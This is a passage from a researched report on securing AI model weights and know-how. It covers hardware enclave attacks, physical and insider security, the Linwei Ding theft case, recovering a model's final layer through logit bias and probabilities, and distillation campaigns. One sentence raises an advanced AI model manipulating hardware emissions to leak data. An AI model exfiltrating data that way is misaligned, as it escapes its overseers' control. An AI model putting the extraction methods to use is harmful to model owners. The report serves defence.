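DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that the memory encryption in these servers doesn't guarantee that data is current. An attacker can therefore make the processor accept old data as new. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) copied a protected virtual machine's memory in readable form on Intel's system, then restored the machine so that it showed no sign of tampering. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers showed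 this only in Intel's default mode. A stronger mode protects one customer's memory from another's, but even in that mode the researchers could make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. The false attestation may be the more serious result for an owner of weights, because the key server would release the key to the attacker's software.

The equipment for each attack fits the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its weakest class of attacker. Access to the machine is much harder to get. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest it could come from data-centre staff or contractors, tampering with hardware in transit, or a government that compels the operator to cooperate. The attacks also require less skill now that the team has published its designs and code. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

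### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as defects in their products. In its response to Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

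The companies' replies are consistent with the limits they had stated before the attacks appeared. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many users adopt the technology because they don't want to trust whoever operates the machine. Those users are relying on a guarantee that the manufacturers don't give.

Updates are unlikely to solve the problem on existing machines. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM, and Intel told the TEE.fail team that it couldn't change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel had recommended its stronger memory mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues later forged an attestation in that mode.

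The best remedy available now is to check which machine is requesting the key. Chuang and colleagues describe verifying that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only individual processors known to be in safe places. Intel suggests something similar, since platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control. A list of approved processors would stop a thief who extracts a key from a server at home. It wouldn't detect an interposer in a machine already on the list, so the approach works only if the building's security keeps attackers away from those machines.

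### Doors, walls, cables and suppliers

The SL5 draft's requirements for the building borrow from US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Every system that can reach the weights over a network must be in a "Red Zone", an area whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft forbids windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised person inside. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, so a technician is never alone with an open server.

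The draft adopts the government's alarm rules, which require guards to respond within five minutes if secret material is accessible outside a locked container, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. An attacker can install a DDRop board in minutes, so even a five-minute response might come too late. The alarm would still let the company remove the affected machines from its approved list before they received another key.

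Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and a well-equipped eavesdropper can sometimes recover information from both. Red Zones therefore have radio shielding and their own power conditioning, and ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second shield that reduces signals by 100 decibels, a 10-billion-fold cut in power, though the draft leaves open whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might manipulate its hardware's emissions to send messages out. Such leaks are probably more dangerous for encryption keys than for weights, because keys are much smaller.

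The draft requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted. Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Links between sites also pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

These protections can fail if the equipment is compromised before it arrives. A chip with a backdoor added at the factory could bypass every other protection, and someone could fit an interposer to a server on its way to the data centre. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Companies should also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware.

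Inspecting a sample of chips is a good way to find a feature that fails on all of them, but a poor way to find a few that have been sabotaged. If one chip in 1,000 has a backdoor and the company inspects 100 chosen at random, it has about a 10% chance of examining a bad one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and it might not recognise the backdoor. Buying from several suppliers reduces the damage one of them can do, but few companies make leading AI chips.

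A laboratory may not need all these measures. Soundproof walls, for example, protect conversations about training methods but not weight files, so a laboratory worried only about its weights could leave them out. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives the same assurance as government accreditation. An outside inspector would be more convincing, particularly to a cloud customer or a regulator.

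### Weights on other people's machines

A provider that rents servers has to rely on the cloud company for physical protection, and on the government of the country where the servers are. It can still use confidential computing to keep out the cloud company's administrators, and the technology probably works best in this setting. Large cloud companies already secure their buildings, and they would lose a great deal of business if their technicians were caught stealing from customers.

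Weights are harder to protect on customers' own servers. Some customers, including governments that want their data to stay within their borders, insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. Because such a customer owns the building and the hardware, it can attempt a physical attack without breaking in and can take as long as it likes.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is meant to make these arrangements safer. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder. The machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and must include it in its attestation, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The broker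 also checks whether the chip's certificates have been revoked, and it withholds the decryption key if any check fails.

The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change. This gives it some of the control a provider has over an API account, but only while the weights stay inside the protected area. A customer who has already extracted the weights can run them elsewhere and ignore the broker.

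The public evidence for the standard is limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a builder would still have to test the protocol on the machines it plans to use.

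Even on real chips, the broker can't distinguish a signature made by a genuine protected machine from one made with a key extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The standard makes casual copying by a customer's staff much harder, but a customer prepared to attack its own servers could probably defeat it.

With phones, cars and other devices, the provider may not even know who has the hardware. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) examines a model inside a protected area on a device whose owner wants to steal the model. It assumes that the distributor first sets up the device over a channel the owner can't tamper with, and that the owner then controls the operating system and every connection to the protected area. It also assumes that the protected area keeps its memory confidential. A provider has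 to make sure that this is true on every device it ships to, because a thief needs to extract the model only once.

Some manufacturers do design chips to resist physical attack. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, as TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports. These chips are for small AI systems outside data centres, so they don't help a provider that runs a very large model.

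### What a contract with the host adds

Pogorelec notes that once weights leave the provider's servers, the provider has no technical way to enforce a contract. Confidential computing fills part of that gap, and a contract can cover some of what the hardware doesn't protect. The contract can require the host to restrict who opens the racks, keep maintenance records, identify the exact processors it will use and let the provider inspect them. It can also require the host to report suspected intrusions and, where the law allows, warn the provider of government demands.

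A contract can also forbid the host from attacking the hardware, which trade secret law might otherwise allow as reverse engineering. US courts disagree about whether to enforce such bans, though a ban in a negotiated agreement is more likely to be enforced than one in terms accepted at sign-up. The agreement should also impose a duty of confidentiality, which helps keep the weights a trade secret.

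But the provider has to discover a breach before it can sue, and DDRop left no sign of tampering inside the victim's virtual machine. Damages may not cover the loss, especially if the contract caps the host's liability. A contract also gives little protection if the host's government has ordered the host to cooperate.

| Where the weights run | Who can reach the hardware | What confidential computing adds | What a contract adds |
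|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own building | Its staff, contractors and intruders | Protection if someone takes over the host | Duties on suppliers and contractors |
| A rented cloud | The cloud company's technicians | Strong protection against remote administrators and hackers | Guarded racks, inspections, and a defendant able to pay |
| A customer's servers | The customer | An obstacle to casual copying | A ban on extraction, and a known customer to sue |
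| Devices sold to the public | Every owner | An obstacle that one skilled owner may overcome | Very little, because the thief may be impossible to identify |

Suppose a large insurer asks the small insurance-claims company described earlier to install its model on the insurer's servers. The insurer has little reason to risk a lawsuit by stealing a specialised model, and it has the money to pay damages if it did. Encrypted weights, attestation and a carefully negotiated contract are probably enough to protect the model.

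A leading laboratory should be much more cautious if a foreign government asks to host its strongest model. The government could attack the hardware in its own building, and the laboratory would have to enforce the contract against a state. Until accelerators can withstand physical attack by their owners, the laboratory would be safer offering an older model that open-weight rivals have already matched, or serving its strongest model from a site the laboratory controls.

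## Limiting what employees and contractors can take

The measures described so far mostly keep weights away from people who don't need them. They help much less against a company's own engineers, who, unlike outside attackers, already have logins and know which files are valuable and where they are. The company can remove access that engineers don't need, including much of their access to weights by using a weight enclave. But engineers have to know a training method to improve it, and they can write what they know in a notebook or remember it.

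Computer-crime law is little help against people who copy files they are allowed to open, so a company has to rely on trade secret law and its contracts. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop insiders who have access to the systems that process its weights, a choice that has drawn criticism.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

For their study of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The study lists 44 ways to acquire a company's know-how, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier list for model weights. Five of the six additions can work without hacking: leaks through former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

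The experts worried most about spies who work through people, and about employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or parties. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones, because these methods depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Know-how is spread across files and people's memories, so a company that guards only its code leaves other ways to take that know-how. Some ideas also deserve less protection than others. Outsiders can infer some from the finished product, as they did with the general concept of reasoning models, and others lose their value within a few weeks, when a rival finds them independently. Since every restriction slows researchers, a company should probably first decide which ideas to leave unprotected.

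The lowest of the study's five levels for know-how adds little to ordinary security. The table gives examples from the other four.

| Level | How the company separates know-how | Rules for staff and devices | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, encrypted devices, a set procedure for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Named compartments with membership lists and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable drives, screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
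| 4 | Encryption between compartments | Two people present for the most sensitive material, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places | Large |
| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | Clearance similar to a government's, no remote work on protected ideas, living quarters on site | Severe |

The study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much these rules would slow research, because four participants had expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest rules were worth having, though neither side denied the rules' drawbacks or the danger of leaks.

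### Compartments

A compartment is a group of people allowed to see a particular set of secrets, together with the systems that hold those secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for know-how, because they limit what any one person can give away. If a foreign intelligence service gets an agent hired, the agent learns about one part of the work, such as data preparation, and can't open files about the rest. At the fourth level, the operating system enforces the boundary between compartments, so even a user with special privileges in one can't read files in another.

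Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartmentalizing information makes this harder. A team that prepares training data may need to know what the architecture team recently discovered. It may also waste months on an experiment that another team has already tried and abandoned. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the ideas people would have had if they were allowed to discuss their work.

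AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secret method to an engineer on another team, even if neither intends a leak. The assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it. The study's fourth level also bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally, which would be a heavy burden for a company that rents its assistant from another provider.

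### Two people for one action

Under two-person authorisation, a system carries out a sensitive action, such as copying weights to a new site, only after two authorised people approve it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires this for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and requires at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company can enforce this with cryptography by splitting a secret between two people so that neither half works alone.

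Suppose that in any year, each person with access to the weights has a 0.5% chance of being willing to steal them. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one is willing is about 22%. Reducing the number of people to ten lowers that chance to about 5%. If a theft requires at least two of those ten to be willing, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that people turn dishonest independently. A thief can recruit a colleague or, more easily, deceive one. An engineer who approves 30 requests a day will soon stop reading them. The US government's security catalogue, which the SL5 draft builds on, suggests rotating approval duty among staff to make collusion harder.

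Two-person authorisation takes little time when the action is rare. Having two people approve each new copy of the weights might take an hour a week, whereas requiring a second signature for every experiment would delay researchers throughout the day. If 400 researchers each lost half an hour a day, the laboratory would lose the work of 25 people. The rule also can't stop anyone from remembering a method and describing it to a new employer.

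### Vetting and monitoring

The SL5 draft divides staff into five tiers according to what they can access. People in the lowest tier go through basic background checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. For the top two tiers, the company interviews the candidates and their references and verifies what they say. Only people in the top tier may go unescorted into the areas that hold the most sensitive systems. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician repairing a server, must have a top-tier employee with them throughout the visit.

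Thiergart and colleagues call this scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance. Vetting may need government help, which they suggest getting through classified contracts, shared government information or new legislation.

People also change after they are hired, so the company has to keep watching. The government catalogue cites evidence that workplace conflict and growing resentment often precede some insider crimes, so an insider-threat team should include personnel managers and lawyers as well as security staff. It also warns that using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns. At the higher levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, staff are asked to report relationships and submit publications for review. Compulsory holidays are another measure, because irregularities often come to light when the person who normally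 runs a system is away.

Researchers with offers from several laboratories may refuse to work under such rules, so if only one company adopts them, it could lose the people whose knowledge it wants to protect. Intrusive monitoring could also cause some of the resentment it is meant to detect.

### Devices and records

Device controls make it harder for people with access to make copies. At the third level for know-how, a company bans removable drives, controls copying and pasting, restricts screenshots and labels sensitive files so that systems can block their transfer. It also uses data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for confidential material. The fourth level adds labels that follow the content into new files, and canary traps, in which the company gives different people slightly different false information so that it can trace a leak to its source.

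None of this prevents someone from photographing a screen with a phone, so the fourth level also bars outside devices from secure research areas.

Logs don't slow anyone down, since they only record who opened or moved a file. But a large company generates far more records than people can read, so it relies on software to flag the suspicious ones. If the software misses a theft, the log is still useful as evidence, but only if someone later has a reason to search it.

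### How Linwei Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems that run its AI data centres. His case is the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, and most of what the public knows about his methods comes from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors, and it let staff open the documents only if their jobs required it. Its software monitored transfers out of the network, logged uploads to services such as Dropbox and raised an alarm if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. Prosecutors listed these precautions because they had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

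Ding was one of the people allowed to see the documents. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023. The method helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because Google's software could not easily match the new PDFs with the originals.

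In June 2022, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

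Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Six days later he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Since he resigned on 26 December, he must have done this after signing the statement.

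Google suspended Ding's access and searched his full network history only after learning on 29 December that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. The search uncovered the year of uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

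Controls on copying and pasting might have stopped Ding at the start, though they would have annoyed thousands of honest engineers. Google could much more easily have searched his upload history on 8 December, since it already had the records and knew that he had sent confidential files to a private account. Instead, it relied on his signed assurance for another three weeks. A company that catches someone with one improper copy should assume there are more until it has checked its own logs and found none.

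Better vetting at the time of hiring would probably have made no difference, since Ding's uploads began three years after he joined.

Ding took documents about infrastructure, and the indictment doesn't accuse him of taking weights. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about how Google designs, builds and organises its AI chips into supercomputers. They came to more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, they would take less than a minute to send at 1 megabit a second, so the egress limits that protect weights would not have stopped them.

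### From 14 convictions to a year in prison

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges.

Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that the prosecution's experts testified that the material would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. His lawyers said he had made personal notes to remember his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

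On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a state-backed talent programme and promised to improve China's computing power, but the judge wanted stronger proof. He upheld the seven theft convictions, but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

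Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding meant to cause any (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a $2,500 fine.

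In October, the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Does the sentence deter anyone?

The financial penalty alone would deter few people, because the restitution is roughly one year of the salary that Rongshu offered, excluding the bonus and shares. For most well-paid engineers, prison, a criminal record and the end of their career at American technology companies would be a much stronger deterrent. Ding also spent more than two years facing a possible sentence of decades.

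But the case also gives dishonest employees some reason to think they could avoid getting caught. Ding copied files for almost a year without triggering an effective response, and he drew attention only when he uploaded more from China and pitched his company at a public event. A more careful thief might have avoided both mistakes. The chance of getting caught generally deters people more than the length of the sentence, so better detection would probably deter staff more than harsher sentences would.

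Courts can also impose much harsher sentences. The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes a 46-month sentence and a $100,000 fine for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches. That technology was for military use, so his sentence is of little help in predicting what the next AI engineer convicted of theft will receive.

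Someone who stole weights might get a longer sentence than Ding, especially if they sold the file or a foreign state used it. Prosecutors could cite the cost of training as a measure of the weights' value. The defence could still repeat the argument Ding's lawyers made, since the company keeps its own copy and may struggle to show how much money it lost.

Deterrence works worst against people who expect to be out of the law's reach. If the FBI had searched Ding's home two days later, he might already have been in Beijing. Sanctions can penalise foreign businesses that benefit from a theft, but they don't recover the documents, and they may have little effect on a company with no American customers or suppliers.

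### A recording device at OpenAI

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

If the accusation is true, the target was conversation, which enclaves and encrypted disks do not protect. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include surveillance inside the building in their list of methods. A company can search rooms for hidden electronics and hold its most sensitive meetings in rooms where devices are banned. Both measures are fairly cheap for a few rooms, but applying them to every meeting would be a serious burden, and an executive discussing next year's training plans may not think of the room as one that needs protection.

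### What a company can demand from people who leave

Companies usually use confidentiality agreements to legally restrict what departing workers can take. Ding's agreement with Google required him to keep its confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies when he left. It also barred him from outside work that competed with Google while he was employed there. These promises allowed Google to sue for breach of contract as well as trade secret theft, and they helped prosecutors show that Google had protected its information.

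A confidentiality agreement can cover a training method or an unpublished result, but it can't prevent engineers from using the general skill they gained on the job. The boundary between the two is often unclear. An engineer who has learned from 200 failed experiments that an approach doesn't work will avoid it at the next company, perhaps without thinking of this as using a secret.

The simplest way around that difficulty would be a non-compete agreement that stops people from joining a rival for a year or two, while their knowledge goes out of date. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, makes these agreements void under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, the state has also refused to recognise agreements signed elsewhere, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one. English courts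 will enforce a non-compete agreement if it is no wider than reasonably necessary.

California courts have also rejected the theory of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can block an employee from taking a new job because the job would supposedly force the employee to use old secrets. Federal trade secret law similarly lets a judge restrict what a former employee does only on evidence of threatened wrongdoing, not merely because of what the person knows.

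The SL5 draft calls for restrictions on people in its top tier after they leave their jobs. A California laboratory could ask them to hand over notes, accept a long exit interview or confirm their confidentiality duties in writing, but it could not use the draft to justify barring them from working for a competitor.

Confidentiality agreements must also allow whistleblowing. US law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An employer that leaves this protection out of its agreement loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee. RAND's study lists protected reporting channels among its measures at the second level. Employees who can safely report a danger have less reason to take documents to a journalist.

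Contractors need the same limits on access as employees, but the AI company has less control over them. A contractor's staff usually sign agreements with their own employer. The AI company should therefore have each person sign an agreement with it directly, or require the contractor to impose equivalent duties on its staff and report any breach.

### Suing former employees and their new employers

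Fierce competition for engineers is another reason for the trade secret suits that Law360 describes. Former employees are much easier to sue than the rivals that hire them.

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secret files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within about a week, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order didn't decide whether he had taken anything, but it came quickly enough to limit the damage if he had.

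xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself, in the suit that a judge dismissed in June 2026. An employer can often prove from its own records that someone copied a file. What happened to the file afterwards is recorded, if at all, on the rival's computers, and a company that can't state a plausible claim never gets permission to search them.

A company can keep upload records for a year or more and review them for every departing engineer. It can also collect work devices before the engineer's last day and ask which personal accounts hold company files. If something is missing, a prompt letter to the new employer makes it harder for that employer to claim ignorance later. Federal law also allows a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of a stolen file without warning the person who has it. This could help when that person is about to leave the country, but the company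 has to discover the copying in time to request the order.

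## Serving a model without giving it away

A provider can vet its engineers and secure its servers, but it still has to send answers to users it doesn't know, some of whom work for competitors. The interface keeps the weights, the code and most of the model's reasoning on the provider's side. It returns the answers and often some technical details, such as the number of hidden reasoning tokens billed to the customer. Some services have also returned the probability the model assigned to each token.

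Outsiders have used a model's replies to copy it in two ways. Parameter extraction calculates the model's weights from the replies, but published attacks have recovered only a small part of any commercial language model. Distillation, which has become by far the bigger problem for providers, uses the replies to train another model to behave similarly.

### Recovering weights through the interface

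In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a complete layer of two commercial models for less than $20 by exploiting how a language model produces its output. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries. Because each list of scores is computed from a much shorter list, the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

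Someone who collects the scores for enough different prompts can count the independent ways in which those scores vary. This count is the model's width, the length of the short list of numbers that the last matrix turns into scores. A standard decomposition of the same data then gives the last matrix itself, except for one transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

No commercial interface returned the full list of scores, but several gave the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used both features to reconstruct the full list over many queries.

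The researchers recovered the last layer of Ada and Babbage, two older OpenAI models, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 they recovered only the width, which cost $200 to $800 depending on the version. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted what they had extracted.

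The last layer holds only a small fraction of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model, it connects a width of 8,192 to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logit bias would stop it, but honest developers use that feature to restrict what a model can write. A provider could preserve some of those uses by letting customers block tokens but not adjust their scores. It could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker could still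 work out the scores from logit bias alone, with more queries.

Later work has been mostly theoretical. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) deals with a mathematically simpler family of models that includes hidden Markov models, an early statistical method for processing language. It cites attacks on other individual parts of language models, such as the procedure for choosing tokens, but none that recovers a whole commercial model. Carlini and colleagues asked whether attacks like theirs were any more dangerous than distillation, and the events of 2026 suggest that they weren't.

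### Training on the answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to possible answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term now also covers training on text the teacher generates. Most outsiders can only use the text, because providers rarely show them the full probabilities.

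The copier usually removes the teacher's bad replies before training the student on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade several attempts by the student at the same task, then reward the attempts with high grades in further training. A grade may be a single digit, so limiting the length of answers would not prevent this use.

The most valuable text to a copier is the model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before its answer. These notes show the approaches it tried and abandoned, which a polished answer leaves out. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies reasoning as a prime target. It also notes that the abilities of a model trained on copied outputs depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

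Much distillation is legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Some also distil competitors' models. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. A provider therefore has to distinguish a prohibited use from a common one, even though the individual requests may look the same.

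### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

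Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. In one campaign, someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

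The numbers grew after the accusations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July. Moonshot's had over 23 million in the same period, and DeepSeek's had 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

Some of the companies also used prompts written by other people. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept copies for training. The requests contained customers' confidential data, including live passwords for a Russian government database. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

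OpenAI disclosed its own case on 30 September. In *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. The operators wanted the model's working, which the service withholds from customers and which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this.

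The US government had taken up the issue by then. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He also promised that the government would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate and develop good defensive practice, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

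In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they listed 18 models for Moonshot, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also argued that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the data it had acquired this way.

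They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in the US called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. The three that Anthropic accused in February hadn't responded either when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

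Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and request data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation, and the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records. Still, three competing providers have described similar behaviour, and the accused companies have not publicly rebutted the details. It seems very likely that large campaigns took place, but the exact totals and the attribution of particular accounts are less certain.

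### Why a limit on each account fails

A provider's simplest defence is to cap how many requests an account can make. But the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of only about 670 each. A programmer using an AI agent could easily make that many requests in a week. The table shows this average for other campaigns, using the totals that Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

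| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
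| Moonshot's relayed customer requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

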